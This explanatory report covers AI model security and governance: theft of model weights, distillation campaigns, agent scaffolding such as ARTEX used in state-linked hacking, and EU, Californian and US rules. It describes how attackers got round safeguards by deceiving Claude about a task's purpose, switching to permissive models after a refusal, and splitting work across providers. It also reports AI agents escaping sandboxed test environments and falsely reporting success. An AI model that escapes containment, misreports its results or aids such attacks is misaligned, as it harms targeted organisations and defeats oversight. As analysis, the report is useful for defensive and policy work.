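A thief who steals a model's weights also gets its refusal training, but this is a small obstacle. OpenAI showed that fine-tuning could remove nearly all of the refusal training from gpt-oss. It is a bigger obstacle if the developer kept knowledge out of the model, because the thief then has to train the model on that knowledge, although this training cost less than $80 in the experiments on small models.

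A very large model also needs a lot of hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their best models, so Moonshot's Kimi K3 serves as an example here. Most of its 2.8 trillion parameters are in groups called experts, and it uses only 16 of 896 experts at a time (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). That reduces calculation but not memory, because the next token may need a different 16. Holding all the weights takes about 70 data-centre chips, which would cost about $47,000 a week to rent at $4 per chip-hour. Storing each weight in a quarter of the space would reduce this to 18 chips and about $12,000 a week, probably with some loss of quality.

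Most individuals could not afford these costs, but a well-funded criminal group could, and they would be negligible for a government. But a thief who rents the chips has to go through a cloud company, which can check who its customers are.

The thief also needs software that can run the model, and the developer may never have published the model's design. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats this kind of know-how as a separate target. The know-how is harder to guard than weights because it is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation.

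A stolen copy also gets no updates. Open models have recently matched closed ones at hacking within four to seven months, so a criminal who stole a model for hacking would have an advantage for about half a year before anyone could download a comparable one.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for how well a company protects its weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. According to a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the researchers started with a list of 38 distinct routes to a model's weights. They sorted attackers into classes by their resources, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state operations, and estimated whether each class could use each route. They then set five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system at that level should be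 able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort against targets of opportunity |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to write detailed requirements for Level 5, describes security that "could plausibly thwart", but is not guaranteed to stop, such operations by attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

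The levels are defined by the attackers a company can withstand, so its security can fall behind as attackers improve, even if its defences stay the same. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources of their own. He proposes a national effort to bring American AI systems to level 5, which suggests that he doesn't expect the companies to get there without help.

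### What developers say they can stop

*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI about data centres and model weights, notes that AI companies' security levels are not public. The speaker adds that some weights have been kept on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though companies increasingly confine them to data centres.

In an October 2026 statement reproduced in Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026), OpenAI said it had designed its security programme to protect against threats ranging from insiders and cybercriminals to nation states. That range covers nearly all of RAND's scale, but OpenAI did not claim that the programme could stop these attackers, and it gave neither a level nor any test results.

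Anthropic was more specific in May 2025, when it introduced stricter security with Claude Opus 4. It said the measures should stop most attackers, including organised criminals, but did not claim they would stop sophisticated insiders or state operations aimed specifically at the company. Its models have become far more capable since then, and their weights are presumably worth more to such insiders and states.

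### The break-ins and the arrest of 2026

Outsiders got into both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, though nobody has reported that they reached any weights. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) describes how three researchers from the firm Hacktron AI entered OpenAI's systems in July. They reached an internal code repository in less than 72 hours, spending under $3,000 on AI services, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward. Someone who stole a model's weights might need such code to run it.

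On 30 September, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data.

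A microphone could record the know-how that RAND describes as leaking through conversation, but not a file of weights. The charge also concerns an insider, who may already have passed many of the checks meant to stop outsiders.

The intrusion at Anthropic became public on 26 October. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, tried for several days to break in and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in under 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service. According to Inc. Russia, those messages included discussions of Anthropic's most advanced models.

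Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached any weights, source code or customer conversations. It had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it cut off access the same day. Both companies have an interest in their version, since Cathedral sells security services and benefits from an alarming result, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company who reviewed the findings, called them significant and thought Anthropic could have done much better.

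Infobae concludes that an AI laboratory is in effect two companies, one that builds models behind strong security and one that handles salaries and meetings with the same software as any ordinary business. This fits what the intruders reached, but the article goes too far when it says that the security around the models stopped all three intrusions. Cathedral says it deliberately kept its access to a minimum, and nothing in the published accounts indicates that anyone seriously tried to reach the weights. The incidents are good evidence that small teams with AI tools can get into a laboratory's business systems, but they provide little evidence about how well the models are protected.

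A successful theft might also stay secret. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) describes an intruder who read employees' discussions of OpenAI's technology in early 2023 but did not reach the systems that held its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, and the story came out more than a year later. A company can also fail to notice an intrusion, especially by the kind of attacker described in levels 4 and 5.

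### Copying through the front door

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It copies some of the other model's abilities through the ordinary service, without access to its weights. Developers do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic and OpenAI object when competitors do it through fake accounts, in breach of the terms of use.

Distillation produces a partial copy, because the new model can learn only from the answers its makers collect. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, says distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller system but can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. Copiers particularly want the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer, because the new model can then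 learn the steps as well as the result.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, first in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and then in a longer report on misuse that September. The September figures below come from unwire.hk's account of the report. An exchange is one request and its answer.

| Company accused | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
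|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure given |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not named | 3.4 million, June to July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, March to April |

Some campaigns seem to have been easier to spot than others. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that the Alibaba traffic came from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of roughly 43,000 exchanges each. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) adds that all the accounts used the same instruction to draw out Claude's reasoning, so Anthropic could attribute them to a single effort.

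According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period it sent nearly 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or between five and six per account per day. A monitor that flagged only unusually busy accounts would miss this traffic, and the requests came from real people.

Anthropic competes with all these companies and made the attributions itself, using internet addresses and data attached to the requests. OpenAI has made similar complaints. According to Just Security, it told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to part of a later effort to extract protected reasoning.

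### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

In the best-known accusation, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote on 22 July 2026 that the government had information that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, which had been released six days earlier. He described an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. Researchers objected to the lack of evidence, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

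The day before Kratsios wrote, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, said that K3 was not a distilled copy of an existing model and that its improvement came from an original design. *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'* (Gokce, 2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's answer to Kratsios, which credited the country's own strength in science and did not discuss K3's training.

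In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, but the passage gives no quantity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, doesn't confirm this. It says that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and from unwire.hk's account that case appears to be Z.ai's. The report describes selected cases, so Moonshot may have used Fable as well.

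Before K3 came out on 16 July, Fable 5 had been available for about 18 days, from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July. That is too short a time to build a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from its answers, but perhaps long enough to improve one in the last stage of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that distilled data is mainly useful at that stage, and that a model's basic abilities come from the long and expensive pre-training before it.

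The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that found K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. That suggests Claude's text was in the training data, but the text could have come from older Claude models or from the public internet. Overall, it seems likely that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, but it is unproven that Fable's answers made much difference. Huang's denial could still be true, since a company can invent a better design and also train it on a competitor's answers.

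### Safeguards and gaps in the copy

Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Classifiers and monitoring don't carry over, because they aren't part of the answers the copier trains on. Refusals could carry over if the copier trained on examples of them, but a company collecting useful answers has good reason to discard refusals. The new model then refuses only what its own developer trains it to refuse. K3 helped the British and American evaluators with offensive hacking when they asked.

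Gaps in knowledge carry over to a distilled model more reliably, up to a point. A model without knowledge of virology can't pass any on, and a classifier that blocks a subject keeps most of it out of the answers collected for distillation. The Decoder suggested that this was why K3 was good at programming but comparatively poor at writing exploits. In this respect a classifier protects better against distillation than against theft, because someone who steals the weights also gets whatever the classifier was blocking.

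GLM-5.3 is the main counterexample. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that Z.ai drew hacking skills from leading American models to build it, and that US government evaluators rated it the most capable open-weight model at hacking up to that time. According to unwire.hk, Z.ai first targeted Fable's hacking ability, then switched to Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, when Anthropic strengthened its protections. So blocking access to an ability in the newest model keeps it out of the copy only if the copier can't get it from the developer's other models or from competitors' models.

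The copier can also supply the missing capability through its own training. A distilled model's pre-training data may include the virology papers that the original's developer removed. Later training can also bring out a skill, as it did with exploit writing in Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's October update to K3.

### Making distillation harder

The new defences Anthropic announced in October cut the amount of data that copiers collected by an estimated 90 to 99 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). The defences mainly protect Claude's written reasoning, using a two-stage classifier and limits on moving that reasoning between accounts. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, and reports a false alarm rate below 0.1 per cent.

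Cutting a campaign the size of Alibaba's by 90 per cent would leave the equivalent of about 15 million exchanges, close to the 16 million that Anthropic reported for three companies together in February. Cutting it by 99 per cent would leave 1.5 million. There is some sign that the defences matter in practice. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with Z.ai's plans as saying that the defences were part of the reason its next flagship model was late.

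The security agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. That would make the data they collect less useful, but a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic dropped a similar hidden measure from Fable 5 in June, after researchers complained.

### How long the weights have to stay secret

All these defences against distillation, like the classifiers for hacking and biology, work only if the developer controls the only copies of the model. Suppose attackers have a 5 per cent chance of stealing a model's weights in a given year. Over three years the chance is about 14 per cent, and improving the classifiers does not reduce it. Deployment-level controls therefore depend on the security of the weights, however well they resist jailbreaks.

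A developer can limit the harm from a theft by keeping complete models on a few closely guarded machines and using copies with reduced capabilities everywhere else. It can also estimate how long the weights need guarding. For hacking, that is mainly until open models catch up, which has recently taken months. Open models could take much longer to catch up on dangerous biology if other developers keep that knowledge out of them, so a company that stops selling a model with that knowledge still has to guard the old weights or delete them.

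## Agents and software built by outsiders

Outsiders can build software around a model without stealing it, either by opening an account with its developer or by downloading the model if its weights are open. This scaffolding gives the model tools and information that its developer didn't choose and may not know about, so tests of the model alone can understate what people can do with it.

### How scaffolding makes a model into an agent

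A language model only produces text, so the scaffolding turns that text into actions. Suppose a programmer builds an agent to repair software. The scaffolding sends the model a description of the fault and a list of tools for tasks such as opening a file or running the program's tests. The model outputs a request to run the tests. The scaffolding runs them and sends back the results, which the model uses to choose its next request. This continues until the tests pass or the agent reaches a limit on time or spending.

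A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for days needs a memory. The scaffolding saves notes on what the model has tried and found, and adds the useful ones to later requests. The scaffolding can also search the web or a private library and add the results, so a model can get biology information that its developer filtered out of the training data.

Larger systems use several agents. One example is ARTEX, a free program for testing network security. iTnews describes it as a *harness*, another word for scaffolding, with no model of its own (*ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*). It gives the user's chosen model a way to run commands, a shared record of discoveries, and a planner that divides the job among agents. According to *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026), a developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 for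 security teams to use on systems they own or have permission to test.

### How much scaffolding adds

Part of the gain comes from letting the model correct its mistakes. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. Without feedback, its chance of completing the task is 0.95 to the 20th power, or 36 per cent. If the scaffolding detects each failure and lets the model try once more, both attempts at a step fail only 0.25 per cent of the time, and the chance of completing the task rises to 95 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for a stronger model, on the same task and on one ten times longer.

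| Success on each step | Steps | Whole task, no second attempts | Whole task, one second attempt per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 36% | 95% |
| 99.5% | 20 | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.5% | 200 | 37% | 99.5% |

The stronger model hardly needs the scaffolding for the short task, but on the long task it gains about as much as the weaker model did on the short one. Real gains are smaller, because a model that fails once is likely to fail again and because scaffolding can't always detect a failed step. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes a study of ARTEX by the security company Check Point. Some agents reported that they had stolen cryptocurrency because a service had returned a "success" message, but the attacker's wallet was empty.

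The best-known measurements of these gains are now mainly of historical interest. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed published results on ways to improve a finished model, including tools, better prompts, scaffolding and picking the best of several answers. They expressed each improvement as a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Most of the methods gave gains of more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. For a model that cost $100 million to train, a fivefold gain on some task is like spending another $400 million on training.

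These figures apply to particular tasks and to models far weaker than today's. Developers have since trained models to use tools and check their own work, so the weights now provide part of what scaffolding used to add.

### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

Recent attacks suggest that simple scaffolding is now enough for AI agents to break into organisations. CrowdStrike studied four groups that used agents this way between May and August 2026. Two had sophisticated scaffolding, but the two with simpler versions still got into numerous organisations, according to Geller (2026) in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*. CrowdStrike concluded that the main limit on such campaigns is how many tokens the attackers can afford, not their skill at engineering the software.

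The least skilled of the four attackers knew little about security. According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026), this attacker gave Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, 819 ready-made "skills" from public collections and got into government and private systems. This was a lot of scaffolding, but other people had written it. Newer models may need less scaffolding, or it may just have become freely available. CrowdStrike was only observing attackers, so it could not tell which by comparing an older and a newer model with the same scaffolding. Either way, a developer assessing its model should assume that even an unskilled attacker will have good scaffolding.

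Scaffolding also lets one person direct much more work. In The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that an attacker working by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of those commands fail, so the attacker doesn't achieve 37 times as much. In one campaign that Check Point examined, agents produced 400,791 messages in pursuit of 292 goals and earned the attacker nothing. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their number of attacks after they began delegating work to AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*.

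The failures cost attackers little money. Another ARTEX user stole more than 300 certificates for signing iPhone apps, three of which passed all the agents' checks. The agents processed about 36 billion tokens over roughly two weeks. Check Point put the cost at $700 to $1,500, or two to four cents per million tokens.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had built its own scaffolding around Claude Code and used it to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

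Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, it spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. The attackers still had to check Claude's findings carefully, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

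The group built its scaffolding mainly from ordinary open-source security tools, which it connected to Claude with its own code. It also misled Claude about who it was and what the work was for. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the overall plan stayed in the scaffolding. The attack is a real example of the missing context that Narayanan and Kapoor described.

Because Claude ran on Anthropic's computers, the company had records of the requests, which at times arrived several per second. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers.

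The bans came too late for the organisations already broken into, and they stopped only the group's use of Claude. The attackers kept the stolen data and the scaffolding, and Anthropic found signs that they had passed their access to some networks on to other teams. Anthropic could not see whether they then connected the scaffolding to another company's model.

### The DeepSeek attacks of October 2026

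In October 2026, CrowdStrike reported a larger operation in 14 countries by a China-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, starting on 17 October. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and US defence and semiconductor firms. The agents ran mostly on a DeepSeek model, and a person gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

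| | 2025 campaign | October 2026 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude, hosted by Anthropic | Mostly DeepSeek, host unknown, and a second model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify |
| Scaffolding | The group's own | ARTEX |
| Targets | About 30 | More than 200 |
| Confirmed break-ins | A handful | Nine |
| Who reported it | The model's developer | A security company |

*China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) gives a much higher figure of 140 compromised targets in its headline. That total includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attackers got in.

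The published accounts don't establish whether Vapor Panda ran the DeepSeek model itself or used a hosted service, though some evidence points to a hosted service. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) refers to "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM", and the FBI describes ARTEX as a tool that connects to outside providers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Amazon found that some ARTEX users, though not necessarily this group, used stolen API keys to access models, which they would not have needed for a model on their own computers.

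The DeepSeek model seems somewhat more likely to have run on a hosted service than on a private server, mainly because hosted use is easier, but nobody has shown this. DeepSeek publishes weights, and Ding and Anderson report that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them locally. ARTEX accepts any service that uses the same programming interface as OpenAI's, and a private server can offer that interface too. Check Point's cost estimates don't show where the model ran, since they apply DeepSeek's prices to a count of tokens and would be the same either way.

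If the attackers used DeepSeek's own service, the company had access to their requests and account details and could have banned them, as Anthropic did in 2025. If they used a copy hosted by another company, only that company could see their requests. If they ran the model themselves, no provider could see their requests.

Hosting a model lets a developer notice abuse only if it looks for it, and DeepSeek might not have intervened even if it had the records. The FBI found that the company's Flash models had no observable guardrails when users described the work as penetration testing. TeamT5's chief analyst told The Straits Times that Chinese hackers choose DeepSeek because it is relatively powerful and has few such guardrails. DeepSeek did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

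Stolen keys also weaken account bans. The account belongs to a legitimate customer, so checking the customer's identity doesn't reveal the attacker. Closing the account cuts off the customer, while the attacker moves to another stolen key.

Price seems to have protected people from attacks using Kimi K3, a more capable model, at least for a time. TeamT5 had recorded no such attacks and thought the model was too expensive for hackers to run. The DeepSeek attacks were much cheaper. In one break-in, Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost roughly $27 to $58 at the rates in Check Point's estimate.

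ARTEX was as hard to withdraw as a published model. Autumn-27 took down the original on 8 October, nine days before Vapor Panda's campaign began, but copies kept circulating. In November, Check Point reported finding 1,608 live installations open to the internet, 882 of them on servers in the United States. The companies that rent out those servers may be better able than any AI developer to shut some of them down, although they would have to distinguish attackers from security teams using ARTEX as intended.

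The attacks still relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and out-of-date software. The security company Kaspersky studied a separate campaign with similar scaffolding and found that the model stayed on the attackers' server and sent ordinary commands to the victim's machines. Existing security software can recognise such commands. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for defences outside the model, though defenders have less time to respond. Microsoft found that another group using ARTEX sometimes went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

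### Tasks divided among models and accounts

Scaffolding normally divides work into small parts, even for honest users, so a control that judges one request at a time can easily miss a harmful task. If all the parts come from one account, the developer can review them together. If they come from several accounts, the developer first has to work out that the accounts are connected. If they go to several companies' models, no single developer has a record of all of them.

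An attacker who targeted South Korean banks in autumn 2026 divided the work among several AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), the attacker connected ARTEX mainly to DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 for other work, and asked Claude for help finding places to sell the stolen data. Two of the banks reported breaches affecting 65,000 people in total. Each company whose service the attacker used could have seen only its own part of the operation.

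An attacker can also change models when one refuses. Check Point examined ten exposed ARTEX installations, three of which had American models configured. It saw safeguards intervene only when an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The safeguards kept Opus from helping further but did not protect the targets, because the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

The NSA, CISA and FBI describe the same problem in distillation, saying that companies spread their requests across providers so that no single provider notices. Developers could detect more of this activity by sharing information about suspicious accounts, though customers would lose some privacy. Sharing information would not help detect misuse of models that attackers run on their own computers.

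### What permissions control

The scaffolding, the operating system or a cloud service enforces an agent's permissions, so they don't depend on the model following instructions.

Suppose an online shop uses a coding agent to fix a bug in its payment software. The shop could give the agent a copy of the code and no network access, or give the same agent full network access and the shop's accounts.

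| | Copy of the code, no network | Full network access and company accounts |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Change the code and run tests | Also look up documentation, install other software and release the repair |
| Likely harm from a serious mistake | A damaged copy, which a programmer can discard | The shop's website could stop working |
| Likely harm from malicious instructions hidden in a file | Harmful code, which a reviewer may catch before release | Also theft of customers' data |

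The model is the same in both cases. The agent without a network is safer but less useful, because a person has to fetch anything it lacks and release the repair. The shop could compromise by allowing connections only to a trusted source of software packages and requiring a programmer to approve each release. Adding monitoring would make this a simple control protocol.

Either the shop or the company that built its agent sets these permissions. A model developer that also supplies the agent, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, can choose cautious defaults, but customers may be able to loosen them. When customers write their own scaffolding, the developer may see that the agent has a tool called "run tests" without knowing whether that tool can reach one folder or the company's whole network.

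Permissions can't restrain an attacker's agent in the same way, because the attacker sets them. The permissions on the target's systems matter instead. In one campaign that Check Point studied, an agent found exposed cloud credentials that let it replace files used to distribute iPhone apps. If those credentials had been read-only, the agent could not have used them to change the files.

### Isolation and the model inside

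Isolation depends on software that may have flaws, and models are getting better at finding them. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents got out of a sealed test environment before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Kimi K3 also got out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, but Ding and Anderson report that it did not try to enter other companies' websites.

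An operator therefore has to judge whether the isolation is strong enough for the model inside it. If the online shop replaces its agent's model with a newer one that is much better at hacking, the same isolation gives less protection, so the shop should test the isolation again before relying on it.

A model that is worse at finding security flaws is easier to contain, which is a reason to limit a model's hacking ability even when all its users are honest. But as Kimi K3.1 Pro showed, removing much of that ability is hard when the model also has to be good at coding.

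## Whether laws and government orders act on the model or its use

Governments that regulate advanced AI also have to decide whether to act on the model or on its use. The European Union, California, the US federal government and China have each written rules for the most capable models. These rules mostly assign duties to developers based on a model's capability, or a rough measure of it such as size, and let developers meet those duties by controlling how they release the model, without removing any of its abilities.

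### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on companies that provide *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, which are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add a model below the threshold based on factors such as its test scores and number of users.

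OpenAI's gpt-oss probably falls below the threshold. Its training took 2.1 million hours of H100 chip time, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations at the speed Maiwald and colleagues assumed, which is a quarter of the threshold. The true figure could be higher because the Act also counts computing used to generate synthetic training data. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice the threshold.

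A company above the threshold must test its model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills it in. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter describe the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Companies can therefore refuse to sign it, as Meta did, but they still have to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

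The safety chapter published by the European Commission (2025) applies to providers of models and not to AI systems, but the measures it gives as examples work on both models and systems.

| Where the measure works | Examples in the Code |
|---|---|
| The model | Filtering training data; fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests |
| The system around it | Monitoring and filtering requests and answers; giving other companies tools to reduce risk |
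| Access | Limiting the API to vetted users; widening access in stages; not publishing the weights at first |

A company can choose among these measures, but according to the law firm Kennedys, it must be able to show why the remaining risks are acceptable given its safeguards. It could therefore keep a dangerous ability in its model and rely on classifiers and vetted access, much as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

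This is harder for a company that publishes its model's weights. The Code requires safeguards to withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning, taking into account how the company releases the model, so a filter that any downloader can delete would do little to meet the requirement. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

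The Code also requires companies to protect their models against theft and unauthorised release throughout the models' life, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. This duty ends when a company publishes the weights, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one people can already download. The Code counts the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the law firm BCLP says companies must report within five days.

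The rules seldom apply to someone who fine-tunes a published model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model takes on the duties of its provider only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. The fine-tuning attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training.

### California's SB 53

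California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. The revenue threshold spares small companies the heavier paperwork, though revenue is unrelated to how dangerous a model is.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the law's main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could cause a catastrophe and what it will do about them. The developer chooses the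 safeguards, which could be data filtering, classifiers or both, but must then keep to what it has published.

According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill defines catastrophic risk to include a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk can come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Deployment includes letting other people copy or modify a model, so the law covers open releases. It also requires large developers to describe how they secure weights they haven't released.

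SB 53's reporting rule for stolen weights is much weaker than the EU's. A theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a stolen copy before anyone had been hurt would apparently not have to report it under this rule, although that is when a warning would be most useful. The developer has 15 days to report an incident that qualifies, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

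SB 53 also partly accounts for scaffolding by excluding harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This protects a developer whose model only wrote an ordinary email for a phishing program, but it could lead to long arguments about an attack like the 2025 espionage campaign, in which the model carried out most of the attack and the attackers' software contained the plan.

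### The US order of 2 June 2026

Under Executive Order 14409, the federal government asks developers to show it their most capable models before releasing them. The order's opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), President Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives.

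The order is voluntary for developers but not for federal agencies:

- Developers may give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release. They may also give early access to "trusted partners". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance, including for publishing a model.
- Agencies must design the framework for this access. They must also speed up the use of AI in cyber defence and give priority to prosecuting attacks that use AI, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, explain.

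The order relies on testing instead of a computing threshold. *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026) reports that the government assesses a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". In principle, a developer could take a large model outside the scheme by removing enough of its hacking ability, which wouldn't work under a rule based on size. But the order provides for classified benchmarks, so outsiders may not be able to check where the cutoff is.

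A developer can take part without changing its model or adding a filter. The benefit is that the government and its partners get a head start on finding and repairing software flaws. Thirty days is short for this. Anthropic's partners had about two months with Mythos Preview before Fable 5 went on sale, and many organisations take longer than that to install updates. If a developer then publishes the weights, the order doesn't restrict what happens next, although prosecutors can pursue people who use them for attacks.

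The scheme may be less voluntary than it looks. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used its export control powers against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and developers that saw this have a strong reason to cooperate. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government had finished the framework in August but had not published it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) argues that keeping the framework unpublished leaves even basic matters unclear, such as which models it covers.

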